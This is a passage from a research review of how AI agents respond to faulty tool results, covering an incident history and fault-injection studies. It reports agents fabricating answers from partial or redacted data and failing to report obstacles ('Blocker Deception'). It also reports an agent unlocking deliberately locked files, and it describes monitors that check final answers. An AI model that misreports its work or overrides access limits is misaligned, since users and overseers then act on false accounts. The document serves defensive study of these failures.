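6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important fix was a few characters long. In simplified form, it looks like this:

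```sh
# Before: the log message goes to standard output
log() { echo "$1"; }

# After: the log message goes to a separate error channel
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }

# The caller saves only what arrives on standard output
signals=$(extract_signals)
```

Wu also made the job remove broken characters and added instructions to the prompts that warn models against treating errors as content.

Checking the HTTP status before saving the response would have stopped the chain at the third step. A type check on the cache would not have helped, because signals and error messages are both free text. Using code instead of a model to pass the data would not have helped either, since code already passed the error messages to the last model.

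Wu argues that the model behaved as expected given its training, and that the system was at fault for giving it polluted input. That is mostly fair, although a more careful model might have recognised a list of error messages and reported it.

The other three fabrications also began with material in the wrong place. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about something unrelated 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received the alert and told the user to change a security setting. In another, a job's prompt to a model mentioned a list of recent papers without saying where the list came from, and the model announced a software release that had never happened. In the last, a weekly review job failed to get an answer from its model, so a backup script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a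 review. The status file recorded that a model had written it, and nobody noticed for weeks.

### Fixes that held and fixes that didn't

Wu's system also runs a daily audit of 827 automated checks. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the audit, as it stood before each one, could not have prevented any of them, although two would have triggered a partial warning. The selection of incidents partly explains this result, because the collection includes only those where the checks had kept passing. A more informative finding is that in 12 of the 15 cases the cause was a kind of problem nobody had thought to check for.

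Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. Other validators also work less well on kinds of fault that their rules don't cover. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) took its rules from records of agents working on other tasks and from public schemas. In a test drawn from a published incident taxonomy, detection fell to 46% for faults outside the vocabulary of those rules.

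Fixing one bug often did not prevent another of the same kind. Two days after Wu fixed a script that used a software library without loading it, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into new validation code in eight other scripts. Each script had an error handler that let it continue if the validation crashed, so all eight skipped the validation and every test still passed.

Wu then wrote general rules, such as always sending log messages to the error channel, but these helped only when the people and models writing code remembered them. Turning a rule into a program that searches the whole codebase for violations worked best. Wu reports that no fault covered by such a program recurred, but the record spans only about two months, so some of the programs had little time to fail.

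The checks could fail silently too. For months, 67 of them ran no code because the audit program looked for their code in the wrong field and counted each empty check as a pass. Wu discovered this after adding a new check and deliberately breaking its rule, which raised no alarm. Wu has since tested every new check this way. The same test would suit a validator for tool results, because a lack of rejections could mean either that all the results are valid or that the validator is broken.

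Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Both were close to the system, and Claude also helped to build the defences and draft the paper. However, all 22 incident reports are public, so others can check the classification.

### Many short reports or one full history

A fault report and an incident history can describe the same failure very differently. If someone had reported the nightly job's fault on GitHub, the title would probably have described a 400 error caused by an invalid character. GPT-4o would have classified it as an explicit error, and the count would not have included the invented crisis. Some of the 10,393 explicit errors may also have led an agent to invent something that went unrecorded, since a thread about a tool usually describes what the tool returned and not how an agent later interpreted it.

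Both taxonomies would have left out the incident because they cover only faults in MCP servers. In Wu's experience, the failures that stayed hidden longest were in the connections between components, such as between a program and the operating system it runs on. A developer who tests only for the faults in the taxonomies would miss such failures.

However, Wu's record can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. Four of the 22 incidents involved fabrication, but a system that doesn't write digests might have none, and one with more careless logging might have dozens. Wu also deliberately left out visible failures, and nobody can include those that are still hidden. The GitHub counts are skewed towards visible faults, so averaging them with Wu's would not give a realistic mix.

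For someone building validators, the GitHub studies are most useful as a list of things to test, such as oversized results, missing fields and failures reported as successes. Wu's history is a better guide to where the checks should go, because it traces an explicit error to the step where it stopped being explicit. Neither source gives a failure rate per call, because nobody counted the successful calls.

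## Experiments on whether agents notice a bad result

In fault injection experiments, researchers corrupt, delay or block a tool's response and record what the agent does next. These experiments measure how agents respond to a fault, not how often the fault occurs in normal use.

An agent that can't read a correct result is unlikely to notice a bad one, so it makes sense to start with correct results.

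### Reading correct results

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, asked 15 models 1,298 questions about real JSON results from services such as hotel booking, car rental and company filings. The results were long, with averages of 24,000 to 74,000 characters depending on the service. The models either answered directly or wrote a Python program that extracted the answer. These are the scores of the two closed models when the prompt included the result's schema:

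| Question | Claude Sonnet 4, direct | Claude Sonnet 4, program | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Find one value | 96% | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| List all entries that meet a condition | 45% | 64% | 42% | 61% |
| Combine entries, for instance by counting | 57% | 78% | 45% | 85% |

The other 13 models were open-weight. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, got the best overall score, 83%, by writing programs. The scoring was strict, so some errors were answers in the wrong format rather than misreadings.

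Noorain and colleagues found that even small models copy numbers reliably from short, artificial tool results. Finding the right number in a long result is harder. When Kate and colleagues lengthened the results from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%.

The researchers also read 50 wrong answers and found that models often took the right field from the wrong record, such as the area of a different hotel room. Another question asked where the first flight of a two-flight journey landed. The model answered Stockholm, where the journey ended, instead of Helsinki, because the result had an `arrivalAirport` field for the whole journey as well as one for each flight. Checking the tool's result can't catch these errors, just as it can't catch the refund that uses another order's total.

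Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points when the researchers cut each result to the parts needed for the answer, about a twelfth of the original length. They used the known answer to decide what to keep, so a real harness would probably gain less.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested trust in tools by giving five models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers from a calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with their best results without a calculator.

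A short warning that the tool can be wrong, with a request to verify its output, helped most of the models. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, Command R+'s from 60% to 84%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. With no warning and no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of outputs correctly, although it had solved only 23% of the problems when the calculator was broken. So it could often recognise wrong numbers that it would otherwise have copied. But warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct outputs. Catching faults is useful only if the model also accepts correct outputs, since it could catch every fault by rejecting everything.

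Newer models still rely too much on their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let agents run code to solve arithmetic problems, then altered the results. They changed the numbers by up to a factor of two and flipped the sign in half the problems. GPT-5.4 nano solved 94% of the problems without a tool, but it gave the altered number as its answer 60% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so only 8% of the time, so the failure is not inherent to language models.

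Altered web search results fooled the agents more often, in 68% of cases on average across 14 models. Trusting a search over memory is often reasonable, so the results are more telling for questions the models had answered correctly without searching. On those questions, they switched to the wrong answer 56% of the time. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 switched 33% to 40% of the time.

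### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice a fault in the middle of a longer job, whereas the model in the calculator experiment had only one output to consider. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, and involved simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Each faulty trial had one fault, after which the tools worked normally again.

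Six models ran 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Another model then read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model wasn't told which trials contained a fault.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Trials | Treated as a problem |
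|---|---|---:|---:|
| Timeout | A timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | An error stating that the tool is unavailable | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | An error rejecting an unknown argument | 284 | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | A result with the right structure and wrong content | 374 | 58.8% |
| None | A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Across the three explicit errors, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. To make the corrupted values plausible, the program changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

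The last row of the table matters because 58.8% on its own suggests that agents catch most corrupted values. But agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had succeeded, so some of their complaints about corrupted values were probably not about the corruption. Suppose that agents notice a share $d$ of corrupted values, and that they complain about 26.8% of the rest for unrelated reasons. Then

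$$d + (1 - d) \times 0.268 = 0.588,$$

which gives $d \approx 0.44$. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. These are rough estimates, because with only 24 tasks the 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% runs from 46% to 71%.

The renamed parameter is a form of schema drift, but Kraishan counts it as an explicit error because the tool rejects the call and returns a message identifying the problem, which the agent only has to read. The renamed field in the refund example produces no error message. The 91.2% therefore applies to tools that reject outdated calls, not to tools whose results change.

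### Reasoning models and a reminder to check

Kraishan's six models form three pairs. Each pair has a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers, and an ordinary model from the same family. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3.

The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points overall. The gap was 17 points for Qwen3, 6 for Claude and 4 for DeepSeek, and only Qwen3's is clearly more than chance. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but recovered about equally often.

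Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a value, but the measures allow other explanations. An agent that notices a fault but doesn't mention it counts as not noticing, which may penalise models that do most of their thinking before they write a message. Any next action that differs from the failed one counts as a change of plan. This includes cases where an agent overlooks a corrupted value and carries on to the next step, and excludes cases where an agent sensibly repeats a call after a timeout.

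Kraishan ran a second set of trials on the two Claude models, adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. The line didn't help. The models noticed 60.6% of corrupted values without it and 59.6% with it. Kraishan's explanation is that checking is harder in the middle of a task than when someone asks about a single output, as in the calculator experiment. The agents may also have had nothing to check against. For example, an agent that has never seen a trading account's true balance has no reason to doubt a returned balance that is 40% too high.

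The effect of a fault was hard to measure, because two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model reached the same final state only 63% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly lowered this figure, to 40%. The figure was 60% with corrupted values, but comparing final states can miss errors, because an agent that reads a wrong balance may change nothing in the account and still report the wrong balance to the user. Some agents also explained away the inconsistency, which comes close to fabrication.

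### ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze to test what agents do when a tool fails and another route may exist. Each task is a graph in which the nodes are tool calls and the arrows show which result feeds which call. There are 100 tasks at each of four levels:

- **C1:** a single chain of tools with no alternatives.
- **C2:** a chain in which one step has a substitute, such as a second weather service.
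- **C3:** a chain in which one sequence of tools can replace another sequence.
- **C4:** a longer chain, of 11 calls on average, with several such choices.

The researchers worked out every valid route in advance, so they could tell a real detour from lucky trial and error. They then ran each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either explicit, such as a "404" error, or implicit, meaning well-formed data with wrong content. It is also either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

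An agent recovers if it retries after a transient fault or finds another route around a permanent one. If no other route exists, it has to stop and report the problem. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

| | Explicit error | Implicit error | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transient | 81% | 28% | 54 points |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% | 21 points |

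The average gap between explicit and implicit errors is 37 points. The top row is better evidence about noticing, because calling the tool again solves the problem in both cases. Scores in the bottom row depend on planning as well as noticing. A model is very unlikely to miss a "404" error, so the 38% mostly reflects what it did next. In one example with permanently corrupted data, the agent recognised the corruption but still went on to the next tool, which counts as a failure.

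Implicit errors in ToolMaze should be easier to spot than Kraishan's corrupted values. The researchers prompted a language model to write errors that could be detected with common sense or basic logic alone. Examples include a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, and a count of ten items above a list of two. Ordinary code could catch some of these, and other researchers have since used ToolMaze to test validators.

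Without the warning in the prompt, the models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 49% with transient explicit errors, 27% with permanent explicit errors, and 6% with either kind of implicit error. With the warning, its success on transient implicit errors rose to 28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 7% to 43%.

Unlike Kraishan's prompt, ToolMaze's helped. It was more specific. It instructed agents to look for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types, and these checks can find the kinds of errors ToolMaze used. It also instructed them to stop if they couldn't complete a step, whereas the standard prompt only instructed them to complete every part of the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents knowing what to do about faults rather than noticing more of them. Yang and colleagues also found that agents adopted fewer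 wrong answers when instructed to verify results.

Giving up seems particularly hard for agents. When errors were explicit and permanent and there was no warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55% of tasks where one step had a substitute, but in only 6% of single chains, where the right response was to give up.

In *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents that use MCP, agents also handled explicit errors better than bad data. Five agent setups, built on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly and just under half of those in which it returned poor data.

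### Does noticing improve with scale?

Zhu and colleagues compared the six open-weight models in their study by size. For every tenfold increase in parameters, success on tasks without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points, while the recovery rate rose by 4.88 points. The ratio of these gains is the basis for their main finding that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than basic task execution.

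The fitted trend is weak evidence for a general rule, because the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The two from the Qwen3.5 family make a fairer comparison, and size made almost no difference to their results on either measure. With the standard prompt, the 397-billion-parameter model completed 42.0% of the tasks without faults and the 35-billion-parameter model 41.5%, and their average recovery rates were 29.6% and 29.5%. The trend therefore depends heavily on differences between developers. It also covers none of the closed models, two of which had the highest overall scores in the study.

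### What counts as noticing

These studies measured different behaviours, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. They also tested different models, and none included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

| Study | The agent passes if it... | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Min and colleagues | Solves the problem anyway, or rejects the output when asked | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command R, Command R+, Gemini 1.5 |
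| Kraishan | Treats the result as a problem in its next message | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Qwen3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Retries, finds another route or stops, as the fault requires | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.7, three Qwen models |
| Yang and colleagues | Keeps the wrong content out of its final answer | 14 mostly small or open-weight models, plus GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 |

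Suppose the order lookup returns a total of −4999. An agent that writes "this total looks odd" but still issues a refund passes Kraishan's measure of noticing the problem and fails Zhu and colleagues'. The results are reversed for an agent that repeats the lookup without comment. Yang and colleagues found the first kind of behaviour in reasoning traces where an agent questioned a result, and even stated the correct value, before giving the user the wrong one without a warning.

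A measure that doesn't depend on what the agent writes would avoid some of these problems. Xu (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, calculates the probability the model assigns to the returned text, given the tool's schema and given the whole conversation. This measure clearly detects incomplete results, but only some inconsistent ones. It also shows only that the model registers something unusual, and the model may still not act on it.

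None of these measures shows whether the agent could have known that the result was wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recorded this for two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Claude Sonnet 5. In one of the faults it tested, an airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't, and only another lookup could reveal this. The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation and failed to notice the discrepancy. In the other 84, it had not yet looked up the reservation again, and in 57 of these it never did.

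Agents can also miss a contradiction within a single result. In another fault, He and colleagues changed a return flight's date to one before the outbound flight, with both dates shown in the result. The agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. A validator could catch this fault by comparing the two dates, but it would have to look up the reservation again to catch the false report.

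## Experiments on what a bad result does to the rest of the task

Researchers measure how a bad result affects the rest of a task by letting the agent finish and comparing its answer with one they know to be correct. Checking only whether the agent noticed the bad result isn't enough, because it may overlook the result and still reach the right answer by another route, or notice it and still mislead the user.

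### Nine faults among real files and databases

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment called RetryRealistic, where agents work with real files and file permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative route to it. The minimum number of tool calls needed ranges from two to seven, depending on the task.

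The researchers injected nine kinds of fault. Three are temporary (a timeout, a network error and a locked database), and a retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six last for the whole run, so the agent has to get the data another way or admit that it can't.

Four models completed 2,100 runs under these conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted an answer as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Overall, 45.6% of the answers were correct, 17.3% were fabrications and 37.1% were honest failures. These are the results for six of the nine faults:

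| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data caused by far the most fabrication. In one run, a tool returned only half of a table's rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct total was $48,750. The agent had added up its rows correctly, and nothing in the result marked it as incomplete.

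The 38.3% probably understates the danger because Kaynar and colleagues count all 307 runs where this fault occurred. In 84 of those runs the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result already had only one row.

Denied permission rarely misled the agents, but it stopped nearly all of them. When the researchers lifted a block on changing file permissions, DeepSeek V4 unlocked the files itself, and its accuracy rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. On a real system, unlocking a file might not be a success, since someone may have locked it on purpose.

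The models also failed in different ways. DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, in 68% and 63% of runs, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the kind of fault explains only 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model 4%, so a different choice of four models could easily reverse the order.

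### Why partial data misleads agents

To rule out the possibility that tasks returning partial data are simply harder, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the faulty call returned within the same task. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. Between the partial and unavailable conditions, the rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, so a weak model may invent an answer whatever it receives.

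The researchers call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that an agent accepts faulty data as soon as it arrives and builds its answer on that data. When data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the tool call at most once in 91% of runs.

Their other evidence for this is weaker. Agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. But the count includes only retries of calls that visibly failed. Calls that return partial data never visibly fail, so all of the partial-data runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. When a tool denied access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs regardless of how often they retried.

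In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) left the model no way to find the right answer. The tool always returned something unusable, so the only honest response was to say so. The main test gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions about fictional records, such as an account balance. When the tool returned `status: error`, the model never gave a dishonest answer. When the tool returned `status: ok` with `[REDACTED]` in place of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The definition of dishonest is strict. It includes answers that repeat an unusable value as if it were real, even though a placeholder would fool few users.

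Truncated results led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time in this test, compared with 38.3% for partial data in RetryRealistic. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, leaving the agent nothing to report, while the agent in the revenue example still had enough rows to calculate a plausible total.

This also limits what a prompt can do. Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before it answered, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every result in that comparison was unusable, so the comparison can't show whether the requirement makes models reject good results. A prompt also can't make an agent admit that its data is incomplete if the agent doesn't know. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to fabricate, which reduced fabrication from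 17.3% to 13.7% overall but left it at about 40% for partial data.

### Four checks on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews every step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

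- **Grounding:** Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool results. It objects if it finds none of them.
- **Surfacing:** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result, then checks again.
- **Recomputation:** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the answer differs. This check runs before any grounding objection, because a correct total need not appear in any tool result.
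- **Drift:** Sonnet judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. The first three checks use code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, performed badly. Of that version's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

| | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
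|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

The full monitor's gains can't be attributed to the four checks alone, because Sonnet also advised the agents as they worked. The two Llama models improved most. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points, partly because the recomputation check sometimes misinterpreted the task.

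With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because it starts reviewing steps only after an error and no error had appeared. The final checks don't help much either. A total of $32,000 passes recomputation because it equals the sum of the rows the agent retrieved. To detect the missing rows, a validator would need information from outside the result, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

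### Does reasoning prevent fabrication?

Kaynar and colleagues repeated the runs without chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data it reached 52%. This seems to contradict Kraishan, who found that reasoning models notice faults less often than ordinary models from the same family.

However, the two studies varied different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none. Kraishan compared models that deliberate at length with models that don't, but instructed both to work step by step, so the ordinary models could reason too. Both results could be correct if a little reasoning helps but a lot more adds no further benefit. The studies also used different measures. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, so an agent that discards a bad value without saying so and finds the right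 one does well. Kraishan's measure may count the same agent as not noticing the bad value.

In both studies, reasoning made little difference to recovery. Kaynar and colleagues' agents gave correct answers just as often without chain of thought (45.5%) as with it (45.6%), and Kraishan's reasoning models recovered about as often as the ordinary ones. The additional fabrications in RetryRealistic replaced honest failures, which fell from 37% to about 29%. Reasoning seems to have helped the agents admit that they had no answer, but not to find one. Settling whether longer reasoning helps agents find correct answers would require varying how long a single model reasons and grading its final answers.

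### When the tools stay broken

Iannillo and colleagues tested agents on the mix of faults they had found in GitHub reports. Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its MCP servers and alters, delays or blocks results. They ran 25 tasks three times each on every pairing of two models with three agent frameworks (software packages that supply the harness). They repeated this without the program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults, which made 1,350 runs in all. GPT-4o mini scored how well each run completed its task. The average score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them.

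This drop reflects the effect of outages more than that of single bad results. Permanent faults make up about 91% of the mix, and once MCP-Injector selects one, the fault affects every later call to every tool, so most agents never received a clean result.

The score also doesn't distinguish honest failures from fabrications. One agent scored zero after telling the user that a map search was unavailable and offering to try another approach. Another converted units from memory without calling a tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task. MCP-Injector doesn't return truncated or partial data, the fault that misled agents most in RetryRealistic.

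The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, did not keep a larger share of its normal score than gpt-oss-20b when faults occurred. The paper's title, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is too strong for this evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 39 points worse to 37 points better. The models also scored about the same without faults, so the extra size gave little benefit on these tasks in general.

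The framework may matter more. Scores fell by about 4.3 points with LangChain, 5.1 with OpenAI's Agents SDK and 5.2 with the framework from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the task-generation method. After a failure, agents using the MCP-Bench framework usually tried another tool, while those using the other two more often stopped calling tools and answered. But the differences in score are barely larger than chance would produce, and the agents didn't face the same number of faults. Those using the MCP-Bench framework made more calls, so they met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. LangChain agents were also the most likely to answer without evidence from a tool, and the judge often rewarded such answers.

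Agents kept working longer when tools returned wrong content than when they returned error messages. Runs averaged 7.5 faults when the tools permanently returned incorrect output and 4.2 when they permanently returned explicit errors. An agent may give up after an error, but it has a reason to continue when the wrong output looks plausible.

### One wrong argument

A tool can also return a correct result for the wrong request. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, created this situation by changing one argument after a model had written its first tool call but before the tool ran. One change replaced London with Manchester in a weather request. Others substituted a different patient or moved a date by 180 days. Every new value was valid, so a schema check would have passed it. In the shop example, the agent would ask for order A-1001 and receive a correct record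 of A-1010.

Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models. In each pair, the same model did the same task with and without the change. The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points. In many runs the altered call never worked, often because the model had made some other mistake in it. Among the 376 pairs where the tools accepted every call in the altered run, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, an increase of 44.7 points. This is probably closer to the harm done by a wrong argument that reaches a tool, but Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the change, so the figure isn't a clean causal estimate.

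The agents rarely recovered. In 286 pairs, a correct answer became wrong. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and 135 of those answers gave values that the correct result didn't support. Another 39 of the 286 were refusals, which count as errors here but are much less harmful than a confident wrong answer.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of about 95% whether or not Gurram changed the argument, so a ranking based only on the increase in errors would have listed the worst agent as the most robust. In 165 of its 175 altered runs, it executed no tool. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call.

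The scoring method mattered just as much. When a panel of three language models judged the same pairs, the measured increase was 2.5 points instead of 22.0. The benchmark's reference answers only describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so the judges had no correct temperature to compare against. Gurram instead recalculated the correct results from the simulated tools and used code to check the tool calls, their arguments, any changes to stored data, and the values in the answer.

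Gurram also tried a simple monitor on GPT-4o mini. It withheld the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks that Gurram could score. Without it, the model got 100 of these tasks wrong. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. List numbering and parts of dates often triggered the number rule by mistake.

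That rule resembles Kaynar and colleagues' grounding check, which is less strict because it flags an answer only when none of the main values appears in a tool result, and then lets the agent revise. Neither check would catch an answer about London that gives Manchester's temperature, because a tool did return that temperature.

### From noticing an error to fixing it

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, examined the steps between noticing a wrong value and recovering from it. They recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows from an industrial platform and chose 167 points where a tool's result mattered to the outcome. At each point, they gave an agent the record so far, with the tool's result either correct, plausible but wrong, or an explicit failure. The agent then finished the task in its own way. In one example of a plausible error, a profile tool labels a user who mainly watches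 local football as interested in blockchain because one video mentioned digital fan tokens.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the value was correct. They completed 51% to 56% after an explicit failure, and only 28% to 40% when the value was silently wrong. Agents could lose the task at any of three steps:

1. **Noticing:** Depending on the model, agents identified the problem and tried to do something about it in 21% to 34% of runs with a silent error.
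2. **Checking the source:** The environment was set up so that repeating the original call would return the correct value. Among agents that noticed, 66% completed the task if they called that tool again and 39% if they didn't.
3. **Using the correction:** In 147 runs an agent called the tool again. It got the correct value in 87 of them and some third value in the other 60, perhaps because it had changed the arguments. Some agents then wasted good evidence. One recovered the right timestamps for a broadcast, redefined the period it was supposed to examine, and chose the wrong comment.

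Every model completed tasks more often than it noticed errors, so some agents must have reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong value, possibly by using other data in the record.

Wrong categories reduced success the most. When the value was a broader or narrower category than the right one, agents kept only 18% of their normal success rate, compared with 61% when it was a similar but incorrect product or other entity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context. An interest in blockchain, for example, seems normal except when compared with what the user watches.

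The researchers then added a step, called a State Checker, in which the agent considers whether to trust each result before using it. In trials on three models, agents detected more errors and called the original tool more often, but completed only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 detected more errors but completed no more tasks.

Silent errors roughly halved success in this test. An error in a randomly chosen value would probably do less harm, because Zhang and colleagues wrote each task so that its answer depended on the altered value. However, a faulty real tool may return the same wrong value when the agent calls it again, which would make recovery harder than it was here.

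### Did the agent have a chance to know?

He et al. built SSCBench to examine whether such results show that agents trust their tools in spite of the evidence. They point out that this inference requires the agent to have seen something that contradicts the false information before first using it. Many fault-injection tests don't record whether or when the agent saw such evidence.

In the airline test, a tool falsely reported that a reservation had been changed. The agent relied on that report in 101 runs, all of which support the claim that the error spread. The agent had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those runs, so the claim that agents ignored contrary evidence rests on those 17.

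The models differed mainly in whether they checked the reservation before using the report. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs. That 100% failure rate is good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't check, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a contradiction.

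The failure rate in these tests reflects the interface as well as the model, and small details of the interface can change it. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs in which they did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which they relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

Automatic grading adds its own errors. A language model judged 20 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault. It wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them, even though it had been given a description of the fault and of what would contradict it. Judging whether an agent later recovered is also difficult. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late, it no longer stood by the false report at the end. But a customer who has already read that the flight is changed may have acted on it.

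By this standard, RITE mostly measures a failure to check, because agents could have repeated the call but usually didn't. The agent that added up half the revenue may have had no sign that rows were missing. In MCP-Injector, most tools were permanently broken, so agents often had no working tool to check against. These experiments all show that bad results cause harm, but they give much less evidence that agents disregard what they have seen.

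### Obstacles that agents don't report

None of these experiments tested OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests those models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

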